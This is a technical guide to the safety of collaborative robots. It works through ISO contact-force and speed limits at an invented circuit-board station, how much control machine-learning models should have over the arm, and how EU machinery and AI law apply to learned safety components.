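| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
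| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Reduced mass with a 9.5 kg robot | 0.56 kg | 7.68 kg |
| Highest contact speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.64 m/s |

These inputs illustrate the method. For a real station, the integrator should take the force limit, mass and stiffness for each part of the body from Annex M of Part 2. The formula uses stiffness in newtons per metre, so 75 N/mm becomes 75,000 N/m. Entering 75 by mistake gives a hand speed of about 43 m/s.

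The chest has a lower speed limit than the hand, even though it is softer. A hand weighs little and gets knocked aside, while the chest has the weight of the trunk behind it and absorbs much more of the robot's energy. A robot arm moving at 1.0 m/s would be within the limit for a free hand but well over the limit for the chest, and neither limit applies to the face. The integrator therefore has to find out which parts of the body the arm could reach. The hand limit is the wrong one to use if a worker can lean forward to look at a board, as people in the Korean accident reports leaned into a robot's path.

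A heavier load lowers the speed limit for the chest more than the limit for the hand. If the robot's effective mass doubled to 19 kg, the hand limit would fall only slightly, to 1.34 m/s, but the chest limit would drop to 0.49 m/s. A change of product can therefore make a station unsafe for one part of the body even when the robot's speed is still within the limit for another.

The model assumes that no outside force acts during the collision, but a robot's motors may keep pushing. The robot's effective mass varies with the arm's posture and direction of movement, so a single figure for the whole arm is an approximation. The model also treats tissue as a perfect spring, which it is not. The formula is useful for choosing a starting speed and for rejecting speeds that are clearly too high, but the integrator still has to measure the result.

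### Clamping and sharp edges

The speeds above apply to what ISO calls transient contact, where the body part can move away. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps a body part against something solid and the person cannot pull free. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 treats contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second, and allows at least twice as much force and pressure in transient contact as in quasi-static contact.

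The permitted speed is much lower if the arm clamps the worker's hand against the bench. The hand cannot move aside, so the formula uses the robot's full 9.5 kg instead of the reduced mass of 0.56 kg. The highest speed for an initial peak force of 280 N then falls from 1.36 to 0.33 m/s.

If the transient limit is twice the sustained one, the arm may press with no more than 140 N after the first half second of contact. Even a slow arm can exceed 140 N if it keeps pushing against a hand, so it needs to detect the contact and stop or back away. A worker also needs a way to get free if the arm stops with a hand underneath it. Both parts of ISO 10218 include requirements on moving a robot without drive power.

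Removing a clamping point is often easier than controlling the force at it. The integrator can move a fixture, raise the arm's lowest position or change the path so that the arm approaches from the side. At the invented station, the gap between the board and its holder is the obvious place to look, since the worker's fingers go there hundreds of times a shift.

How much a contact hurts depends on pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact, so even a modest force can cause pain or injury if the area is small. A Class I robot may exert 50 N. Over 0.5 cm², that force produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which Ferraro and colleagues place below the onset of pain for any part of the body. If the same force acts through 1 cm of the edge of a circuit board 1.6 mm thick, the area is 0.16 cm² and the pressure is over 300 N/cm².

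IBF Solutions advises that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter most for broad or padded surfaces such as the arm itself. A contact has to satisfy both limits. A robot supplier's data sheet doesn't cover the gripper that the integrator adds or the part it will carry, and both may have edges. Padding, rounded corners, a shroud around the gripper, and turning the part so that its flat side faces the direction of travel all spread the force over a larger area.

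For some tools, no useful speed is safe. A needle or blade can break the skin at a low force, and a hot surface burns at any speed. Such tools need a cover or a task design that keeps people away while the tool is exposed. ISO also excludes some hazards from Part 2, including inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A station that handles them needs further assessment, even if its contact forces are low.

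### The pain tests behind the limits

The contact limits come largely from measurements of the pressure at which contact starts to hurt. Zanella and colleagues describe how researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The researchers used algometry, pressing an instrument on the skin with increasing force until the person reported pain. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the instrument had a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges. ISO/TS 15066 also draws on earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers, which were based on a low risk of minor injury.

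Pain is a practical measure because researchers can ethically test it on volunteers, unlike injuries such as broken fingers. Using pain as the limit also adds some safety margin, since pressure from a blunt object usually hurts before it injures. But Zanella and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether safety means only preventing injury or also sparing workers pain and discomfort. The answer affects how fast robots may run, and limits that are too strict would keep them from doing useful work.

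The tests measured slow, steady pressure, but a robot in a factory usually hits someone before it presses on them. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets the limits for brief contact at least twice as high as those for steady pressure. Zanella and colleagues regard this as consistent with experimental evidence, but the speed limits depend heavily on it. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so without the doubling, the limits at the invented station would fall to 0.68 m/s for the hand and 0.32 m/s for the chest.

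The participants were also healthy, and a worker with arthritis or a recent hand injury may feel pain at a much lower pressure. The tests measured when a single press becomes painful, so they don't show whether repeated bumps during a shift are acceptable. At the invented station, one contact in every 20 reaches would mean 24 contacts a day. Contact should be an occasional accident. If it happens daily, the station needs a new layout, even if every measurement is within the limits.

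The instrument was also blunt, so results from its 1.4 cm² surface are of little use in judging contact with a sharp corner. In the final draft of Part 1, Ferraro and colleagues found that one passage of the Class I force test used a minimum contact area of 0.5 cm² and another used 1 cm². A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm² over the smaller area and 50 N/cm² over the larger. They also found no clear definition of "clamping force". Zanella and colleagues warn more generally that ambiguities in the standards can lead to inconsistent risk assessments and underestimated hazards.

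The limits are still useful, because a station that exceeds them clearly has a problem. But a station that just meets them may still hurt some people, which is a good reason to leave a margin, particularly where contact is likely or the worker cannot easily pull away.

### Measuring at the finished station

The integrator should measure contact forces at the real station, with the real gripper, part and program. Part 2 includes an annex on validating power and force limiting, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a separate technical report on test methods. At the Slovenian factory, the arm failed such checks at full capacity, and engineers had to slow it down.

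The team uses the hazard list to identify where the arm could touch someone and which part of the body it would touch. At each place, the arm runs its normal program into a measuring instrument, typically a force gauge behind a spring and a soft pad that imitate that part of the body. A pressure-sensitive film on top shows whether a corner or edge concentrates the force. The team records the initial peak force, the force that remains after half a second and the highest pressure, and compares each with its own limit. Several runs are better than one, and the tests should include the heaviest part and the arm's most awkward posture.

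The way the tester mounts the gauge affects the reading. A gauge bolted to the bench cannot move away when hit, so it reproduces clamping. In the simple model above, a fixed gauge with the stiffness of a hand would register about 840 N when the arm hits it at 1.0 m/s, whereas the force on a free hand would be about 210 N. For the chest, the two figures differ by only about 11%. A measurement report should therefore state whether the test simulated clamped or free contact and how the tester allowed for the difference. Otherwise, readers cannot judge from the reading whether the contact is dangerous.

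To set the separation distance, the team should measure the time from a person entering the sensor's field to the arm coming to rest, and how far the arm travels in that time. Part 1 contains a normative annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and distance, but the manufacturer's figures may not match the load and speed at a particular station. Part 1 also includes safety functions that limit stopping time and distance. If the integrator relies on one, its setting should match the value used to calculate the separation distance.

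These results depend on several software settings, including the speed limit, the size of the protected area, the weight of the load and the position of the tool. Someone who fits a heavier gripper and forgets to enter its weight has changed the test conditions without touching a safeguard. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter here because a person with remote access could change a limit that protects someone's hand. The employer should keep a dated copy of the settings with the measurement report, restrict who can change the settings and regularly check them against the copy.

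Later changes may require new measurements. Ferraro and colleagues note that, under Part 1, the manufacturer must provide instructions for the tests needed after a change of components or the addition of equipment that can affect the safety functions. The employer should also consider which tests are needed after changes that don't alter the robot itself. At the invented station, a new circuit board with the same weight but a sharper edge would pass the old force test but could fail a pressure test.

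## Deciding what machine learning may control

The speed limits and separation distances at a station protect people only if the arm stays within them. A model that can change the arm's path, its speed or when it stops can invalidate the measurements behind those limits. Before anyone connects a model to the robot, the employer has to decide how much the model may control. It helps to consider what would still protect the worker if the model produced its worst possible output at the worst moment.

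What machine learning may control at the invented station depends on which of three designs the integrator builds. The names in the table are for convenience, and suppliers may use others.

| Design | What the model does | What protects the worker if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Flags boards for the worker to judge | The station's safeguards, which the model cannot affect |
| Bounded | Chooses the arm's path and speed | A separate conventional controller that enforces fixed limits |
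| Protective | Detects people and makes the arm slow down or stop | Nothing, unless another safeguard covers the same hazard |

### A model that only advises

An advisory model helps the employer inspect boards without controlling the arm. At the hypothetical station, the model finds 19 of the 20 defective boards. A retrained version that found only 18 would let one more defective board through, but the arm would not hit a person any harder, so the employer would not have to repeat the contact measurements.

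The design fails when operators rely on recommendations too much or too little. This usually results in a scrapped or faulty board, but it can injure someone if the recommendation concerns safety, as with the defective gripper. Suggested settings need the same caution. For example, a model might propose a higher arm speed to make up for lost time. If the operator accepts, the arm will move at a speed for which nobody has measured the contact force. The screen should never offer a setting outside the range the integrator tested.

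The integrator has to prove that the model's output cannot reach the robot's controls, and can start with a drawing of the data connections. A tester can then unplug the model's computer in the middle of a cycle, reconnect it and feed it nonsense, such as pictures of an empty bench. The arm should move exactly as before. The tester should also look for a menu option that applies recommendations automatically. These checks do not show whether workers catch the model's mistakes.

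### A model that moves the arm within fixed limits

A bounded model issues commands to the arm, while a separate safety controller enforces the top speed, the permitted space and the protective stop. At the hypothetical station, the model might plan a new path for each board so that the arm could pick boards from a loosely packed tray. The safety controller is a computer that does little except read the safety sensors, check itself for faults and stop the arm when something is wrong. It uses no machine learning, and the model cannot change its settings.

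Machine learning gives the employer a robot that copes with variation. In bin picking, the model selects a grip and conventional software usually plans the movement. A learned control policy instead turns camera images directly into arm movements. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in November 2025 that one of its policies had assembled cardboard boxes for packaging in a factory. A count of finished boxes shows that a policy can do the job, but not how the arm moves when a person's forearm appears where the training images had none. A high success rate therefore does not justify relaxing the limits.

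Nobody can list every path that such a model might choose, so the limits have to be safe for all of them. With a fixed program, the integrator might show that the arm could touch only the worker's free hand, which would allow 1.36 m/s at the invented station. The limit drops to 0.64 m/s if a model can send the arm towards the worker's chest, and to 0.33 m/s if it can press a hand against the bench. Slowing the arm may lose more time than the flexible paths save. The integrator can regain some speed by shrinking the permitted space until the arm can't reach the chest or the bench.

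The boundary of that space needs a margin because a simple safety controller reacts only once the arm has crossed it. At 1.0 m/s, the arm would then travel another 0.10 m before it started braking and 0.15 m while braking, so a boundary 10 cm from the worker would be too close.

Some movements can cause harm without breaking a speed or space limit. For example, the model could open the gripper above someone's foot, or turn the sharp edge of a board towards a hand. The integrator has to find these cases in the hazard list and block each one separately, such as by allowing the gripper to open only above the holder or the tray.

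*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes close to describing this design in its rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a disputed term. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

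A tester can prove that the limits work by bypassing the model and sending bad commands straight to the robot, such as full speed towards the bench or a move outside the permitted space. The safety controller should stop every one. The result does not depend on the model, so it still holds after a software update, provided the update cannot alter the safety controller and nobody has changed the tool, load or layout. This is a strong reason to prefer a bounded model to a protective one.

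### A model that protects people

A laser scanner registers that something has entered an area but not what it is. A learned detector may be able to tell a person from a trolley, so the arm would make fewer unnecessary stops. It can also detect hazards that are covered at most stations only by a warning in the manual.

*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, in which a lathe and a small robot arm share a workspace. Operators wear radio tags in their overalls, and antennas around the machine locate them. Cameras feed a learned model that detects people, while other software reads printed markers on the guards and other parts. Hand-written rules combine the results. For instance, if the lathe is on and in automatic mode while its door is open, the system reports that someone has tampered with the door. Depending on the hazard,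 it raises an alarm or sends a stop signal.

The wiring follows conventional practice. The computer that runs the rules sends an "AI-Ready" signal over two channels to the lathe's safety controller. If the signal breaks off or the channels disagree, the machines stop. This protects against a cut cable or a crashed computer, but not against a camera model that fails to detect a person, because both channels then carry the same false all-clear signal.

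The prototype also shows how to recognise a protective model. The robot's collaborative mode is available only when the supervisory system is running, so anyone working beside the arm in that mode depends on the system. If the system had only added stops to a station that was already acceptable without it, a missed detection would have left the original protection in place. Someone assessing a station should therefore ask what the robot may do with the model on that it may not do with the model off. If the robot may move faster near people only when the model is on, the model performs a safety function, however the supplier describes it.

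The supplier of a protective model has to prove more than the supplier of a bounded one. The evidence should show how often the model misses a person in the station's conditions, including poor light, unusual clothing and people who are crouching or partly hidden. It should also give the longest time detection can take, since any delay increases the separation distance, and describe what the model does when dirt covers the lens. Separate evidence must show that a fault in the computer or sensors will stop the arm.

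### What a performance level measures

That last piece of evidence is normally a performance level. ISO 13849-1, which defines these levels, gives each a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
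| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The limit of 4.43 in ten million that ISO 10218 offers as one route to level d lies inside the range for that level.

Engineers calculate the figure from how long each relay, sensor and processor is likely to last, whether a second channel could still stop the arm if the first failed, and what share of faults the system would detect by itself. For example, if a relay contact welds shut and can no longer cut the motor's power, a second relay cuts it instead, and a self-test detects the first relay's fault before the second one also fails.

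This calculation works because manufacturers can measure how fast parts wear out, and because a welded contact can be detected. Mistakes in design and software don't occur at a measurable rate, so for these the standard requires careful methods, including written specifications, reviews and tests. These methods assume that a person can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

A learned detector fits neither half of the scheme. It can miss a person even when every component works, so the hardware figure does not cover this error. A reviewer also cannot trace the error to a faulty line of code, because no line contains the rule for recognising a person. The detector's behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Di Paco and colleagues acknowledge that determining the performance level of their supervisory system "poses challenges".

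Conventional sensors can also miss people, but the maker of a laser scanner can state the smallest and darkest object it will detect at a given distance, and the integrator can place the scanner accordingly. No comparable statement exists for all the ways a person might appear on camera.

### One missed approach in a thousand

Suppose the invented station uses a learned detector that misses one approach in 1,000. This sounds good for an image classifier. The worker reaches into the robot's area 60 times an hour, so the detector misses:

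60 approaches per hour × 1/1,000 = 0.06 approaches per hour

A rate of 0.06 misses per hour is about one miss every 17 hours, or roughly one every two shifts. This is 60,000 times the limit for level d, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

The comparison only illustrates scale, because the level d figure covers random hardware failures and the 0.06 figure covers wrong outputs from working equipment. A miss also doesn't necessarily cause an injury, since the arm may be elsewhere or moving slowly enough for contact to stay within the limits. If the detector is meant to slow the arm from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s, a miss matters most when the arm hits the worker's chest, for which the limit is 0.64 m/s.

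Still, ordinary improvement cannot close the gap. At 60 approaches an hour, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 60 million to stay below 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. Testing for this at a single station is impractical. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in N takes about 3N trials without a failure. Here that means 180 million approaches, or over 340 years of continuous running. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 approaches without a miss, or 50 hours of production.

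An average can also hide a group of people whom the detector often misses. Suppose all the misses occur in the 2% of approaches where workers wear long black gloves. The detector then misses one in 20 of those approaches, and a worker who wears the gloves all day goes undetected three times an hour. Hardware faults are unlikely to affect one worker so much more than others. A test report should therefore give separate results for different clothing, lighting and postures. It should count misses per approach rather than per camera image, because the detector may miss a hand in one image and find it in the next.

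A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Di Paco and colleagues combine cameras with radio tags, reasoning that an error would get through only if both failed together. If each independently missed one approach in 1,000, both would miss one in a million, and the invented station would have 0.00006 misses an hour. That is still 60 times the level d figure. If the tags failed one in ten times the camera failed, perhaps because a visitor without a tag was standing in deep shadow, the rate would be 0.006 an hour.

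The same authors expect the combination to reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, which a simple rule cannot do. If either sensor can stop the arm, fewer people go undetected but there are more needless stops. If both must agree, the reverse happens. Letting either sensor stop the arm is the sensible choice for protecting people.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

In 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a technical report on the problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers the use of AI inside a safety function, the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The first two correspond to the protective and bounded designs.

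The report sorts AI techniques into three classes, which are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218. For Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they can apply those standards only in part, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A deep neural network that detects people would be hard to qualify as Class I, so its supplier should be able to name the additional methods.

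TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little. ISO and the IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A buyer whose supplier cites TS 22440 should ask what date the text carries and whether it was still a draft.

### Testing a vendor's claim

On 2 January 2026 Algorized (2026), which develops models for sensing people, announced a "Predictive Safety Engine" together with the robot maker KUKA. According to the announcement, the model runs on KUKA's robot arm and uses radar to detect people, even those who are motionless or partly hidden. It predicts what they are about to do and adjusts the arm's speed "without ever stopping".

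The only certification the announcement mentions is "SIL2", which refers to the Texas Instruments radar sensor, not the model. SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale parallel to performance levels, and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d. A certificate for a radar sensor can show that its hardware detects its own faults, but not that another company's software will interpret the signal correctly.

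The prediction needs the closest scrutiny. A conventional separation distance assumes that the person may walk straight at the arm. A system that keeps the arm moving fast because it predicts that someone will walk past no longer makes this assumption. If the person turns to pick up a dropped screw instead, the distance may be too short.

The announcement also promises "zero latency", which no detector can deliver. A resting adult takes a breath every three to five seconds, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 m in three seconds, so sensing breathing is too slow to stop the arm for someone walking in. It could help keep the arm from restarting beside a technician who is sitting still, but it would not replace lockout.

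In the same announcement, KUKA's chief executive, Christoph Schell, describes building AI on top of the company's "deterministic capabilities". This may mean that a conventional safety controller still enforces the limits. If so, the product is a bounded model with a misleading name. A buyer can find out by asking for the certificate and checking which component, software version and safety function it covers. The buyer should also ask which safeguards remain, and how fast the arm may move, when the model is off.

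### The Machinery Regulation

European Union law also distinguishes between a model that performs a safety function and one that does not. The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains, applies in every member state without national legislation. The text first gave the date as 14 January, but this was corrected in July 2023, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

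Most manufacturers can assess their own machines and declare that they meet the requirements. For some products, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories for which this is compulsory, two of which concern machine learning:

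- safety components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches"
- machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has placed the system on the market separately

For machinery in the second category, the notified body assesses only the learned system. If a manufacturer buys a learned safety component that has already passed its assessment, building it into a machine does not by itself require another assessment.

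Neither category covers an advisory model that flags boards. A bounded model should also fall outside both, as long as the conventional controller ensures the safety functions. The manufacturer still has to show that the arm stays within its task and movement space.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an employer that builds machinery for its own use has a manufacturer's duties, even if it sells nothing. This would include the Slovenian factory if it programmed a similar station after January 2027. An employer can also take on these duties by changing a machine. Suppose the employer at the invented station lets the flagging model choose the arm's path. This is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard that needs significant new protective measures. In that case, the employer must carry out a new conformity assessment before using the station.

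Manufacturers must also design machinery so that, where applicable, users can test its safety functions, and must describe any specific test procedures. Anyone buying a station with a learned detector should ask for that procedure, and should be wary if it only checks that a green light is on.

### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Suppliers train most factory models before installing them and freeze their parameters until the next update. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a notified body must assess a frozen model that detects people.

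On the narrow reading, it need not. In ordinary language, something that cannot change is not evolving. Recital 55, one of the regulation's introductory remarks, gives this reading some support by excluding software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". If every learned model counted as self-evolving, "self-evolving" would also add nothing to "using machine learning approaches".

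The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. It considers any learned behaviour relevant, whether learned before or after installation, and says a frozen neural network is as hard to predict as one that is still adapting. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it stands to gain if more products need one. But the text partly supports its view. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by features such as data dependency and opacity, and a frozen network has both. Recital 55 also sets two conditions for the exclusion, and a frozen detector may meet only one. It may be incapable of further learning, but it is doubtful that anyone "programmed" it in the sense intended.

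Under the narrow reading, a supplier could avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing its model and releasing a new version every month, even though the machine's behaviour would change with each version.

An official guide is being written, but it cannot settle the question. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the guide will not be binding, and the group writing it has a subgroup on AI. In a dispute over seat belts at the same meeting, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission has released draft chapters, which may still change.

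The dispute may matter less for a detector sold as a separate product. Protective devices that detect people are on a second list, whatever technology they use. Manufacturers of listed products may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product, as the European Commission minutes confirm. The Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to add restrictions where they failed to cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Until a suitable standard exists, a frozen detector sold separately will probably need outside assessment whichever reading is correct. The dispute matters more for a frozen model that a manufacturer builds into its own robot and never sells separately.

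Certificates issued under the Machinery Directive stay valid until their expiry date, but a product that must meet new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements. A buyer shown a certificate from 2024 should therefore ask whether it covers the machine-learning model.

### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, control of training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of a list of product laws, so these requirements were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, in addition to the Machinery Regulation.

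*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, so only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

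These acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, first have two months to object and can extend this to four. The Commission therefore has to adopt the acts by early June 2028 at the latest, or by early April to allow for an extension. Adopting them that late would leave manufacturers very little time to adapt.

The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, user assistance or performance does not qualify, so the defect flags at the invented station are excluded. A model that speeds up the arm when it predicts that nobody is nearby would qualify, even if the supplier sold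 it as a productivity tool, because its failure could injure someone.

A safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the product also has to undergo third-party assessment. If a manufacturer may assess a frozen detector itself, the detector could therefore be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

### Simplification and the unions' objection

Supporters of the change argue that two laws would have covered the same machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. In principle, its manufacturer no longer has to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties without dropping them, but that the result depends on what the delegated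 acts contain. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and promises an equivalent level of health and safety.

In an article for Social Europe objecting to the change, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a forklift driver whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to explain the failure. The ETUC argues that the change replaced clear duties with rules that nobody has written yet, after lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. It also rejects the argument about duplication, which the AI Act already had ways to avoid. The recitals of the 2026 regulation support this point by listing three provisions of the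 AI Act that let manufacturers include AI checks in their existing procedures.

Until standards under the Machinery Regulation exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. The ETUC objects that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. This objection is sound because the Commission has yet to add the duties that those standards would help to meet.

The ETUC's complaint about a two-year gap is weaker. The 2026 regulation also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other listed products to 2 August 2028, so robot makers would not have faced those duties sooner even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move matters if the Commission is late, because the duties for machinery begin only once the Commission has written them, whereas those for the other products begin automatically on that date. The concern about the definition of a safety component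 also relates mainly to future changes, because the forklift's brake would still qualify under the current wording.

Some rules apply before August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and that the manufacturer keep the data available for a year. Such data might have explained the forklift's failure, if a frozen model counts as self-evolving. But the regulation reserves the data for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them. An employer ordering a station now can use the purchase contract to require a log that its staff and the safety representative can read.

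## Dividing tasks and authority between worker and machine

Once the employer knows what the model may control, it still has to decide who can stop the arm, restart it, reject a flag, change a setting, rewrite the program or retrain the model, because a rule that "a human stays in charge" does not specify this. It helps more to ask how much time each decision allows and whether the person responsible can get the necessary information in that time.

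### Who can decide in time

The arm at the invented station moves at 1.0 m/s. Suppose a colleague watches it with a hand beside the emergency stop and needs half a second to notice a problem and press the button. The arm travels 0.5 m in that time and another 0.15 m while braking, for a total of 0.65 m. The automatic system reacts in 0.1 seconds, so it stops the arm within 0.25 m. If the worker's chest is 0.4 m away, only the automatic stop prevents the collision.

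Half a second is also optimistic, because it assumes the colleague is looking at the arm at the right moment. If the colleague takes two seconds to notice the problem, the arm could travel 2.15 m, which is more than the reach of many cobots. The worker reaches into the area once a minute, so the colleague would have to stay alert through 480 reaches a shift. A person watching the arm therefore cannot be the safeguard against a collision.

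A defect flag allows much more time. The worker handles 1,000 boards in eight hours, or one every 29 seconds, and a delay does not damage the board. Even if each of the 68 flagged boards took a full minute, the worker would still have about 26 seconds for each of the others. But the line has to let a board wait. If a conveyor carries it away after five seconds, the worker does not have time to review it properly.

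### What an emergency stop can do

Emergency stops seem to contradict the argument that people are too slow to help, since they would be pointless if that were true. EU-OSHA states that every collaborative workplace must have an emergency stop and that the operator must be able to stop the robot with a single action.

The stop button is useful when a danger lasts longer than a person's reaction time, for example when the arm is pinning someone's hand or the gripper is dropping one board after another. A worker may also notice something that no sensor covers, such as a burning smell. Pressing the button can then limit an injury or prevent another, but it cannot prevent a collision that is a quarter of a second away.

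The enabling device used for teaching is a better counterexample. Human reactions do add protection there, because the arm moves at only a quarter of its production speed and the person teaching it is already holding the switch and watching the arm. In production, the worker is looking at a circuit board instead of the arm.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action midway may create new risks. At the invented station, the gripper should keep holding its board after a stop, and the arm should not return to its starting position by itself, because someone's hand may be in the way. If a model controls the arm's path, the integrator also has to decide what the arm does when someone switches the model off. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authority at random points in its cycle and comparing its behavior with the approved plan.

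### Assigning each decision

This is one reasonable division for the invented station. A small firm may give several of these roles to one person.

| Decision | Who decides | Information needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an approaching person | Safety controller | Distance between person and arm | 0.1 seconds before braking starts |
| Press the emergency stop | Anyone, without permission | What they see, hear or smell | As long as the danger lasts |
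| Override a recommendation | Operator | The board, the marked spot and how often such flags are wrong | About 29 seconds, or longer if the board can wait |
| Restart | Operator after a routine stop; team leader after a fault, emergency stop or collision | The cause of the stop and a clear view of the area | No deadline |
| Change a setting | Team leader for inspection settings within an approved range; safety engineer for anything that affects the arm | The effect on missed defects and false alarms, or on the safety measurements | Hours or days |
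| Change the program | Integrator or an authorised engineer | The hazard list and the measurement report | Days, including new tests |
| Retrain the model | The person responsible for the model, with the quality manager's approval | Results of the old and new versions on the same boards | Weeks |

Decisions that allow more time tend to affect more boards or more people. An operator who wrongly rejects a flag lets one bad board through, whereas a badly retrained model may miss the same defect on every shift. The slower decisions should therefore go through more checks, which the extra time allows.

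A worker can stop the robot without permission, but restarting it sometimes requires permission because a restart at the wrong moment can crush a hand, whereas a needless stop loses a little output. EU-OSHA describes a deliberate restart by the operator from outside the shared space, but a robot in a monitored stop may resume by itself. The employer should write down which stops allow an automatic restart. These can include stops for a planned reach, but not stops for a detected fault. After an unintended collision, EU-OSHA also expects someone to check whether the worker is fit to continue and whether the station is still set up correctly. The team leader should not restart the arm until both checks are complete.

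Changing an inspection setting can do harm even though it doesn't move the arm. Suppose the team leader is tired of 49 false alarms a shift and makes the model flag only boards it rates as very likely to be defective. False alarms fall to 20, but the model now catches 15 defects instead of 19. The station may seem to work better with fewer false alarms, but the worker now has to find five defects without help instead of one. Anyone changing this setting should first see the expected numbers of both false alarms and missed defects.

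Workers' past decisions are convenient data for retraining the model, but they can reinforce its mistakes. If a worker accepted a false alarm, the record lists a good board as defective, and a model trained on that record learns to repeat the mistake. The training set should include only boards that someone has examined independently of the model.

### Rejecting a flag from outside the robot's area

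A worker should be able to reject a recommendation without reaching towards the arm. If the reject button were behind the board holder, a worker who correctly rejected 49 false alarms in a shift would make 49 reaches on top of the 480 that the integrator planned for. They would come at irregular moments, and perhaps nobody has measured the contact forces behind the holder.

The layout would also discourage workers from disagreeing with the model, because rejecting a flag, unlike accepting one, would mean putting a hand near a moving machine. The buttons for accepting and rejecting should therefore be side by side on the bench, and the arm should deliver doubtful boards to a tray outside its reach.

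### When the worker and the model disagree

Operators can settle most disagreements themselves, but they need a procedure for boards they are unsure about and for any board whose failure could injure someone.

1. **Flag the disagreement.** The operator presses one button and does not have to type an explanation.
2. **Hold the part.** The board goes into a marked tray, and the software blocks its serial number from shipping.
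3. **Preserve the evidence.** The software saves the image, the model's output, its version and its settings. The operator leaves the board uncleaned, because wiping it may remove the dust that caused the flag.
4. **Decide.** A named second person examines the board, preferably before learning what the operator and the model concluded. If nobody decides by the end of the shift, the board stays on hold.
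5. **Record the decision.** The entry gives the reason in terms of the board, such as "2 mm scratch, no damage to the track", and the name of the person who decided.
6. **Hand over to the next shift.** The incoming team leader receives the open cases and a note of any pattern, such as repeated flags at the same solder joint.

If five boards a shift go through this procedure at ten minutes each, the second person needs 50 minutes. Sending all 49 false alarms through it would take more than eight hours, so the employer has to define which boards qualify.

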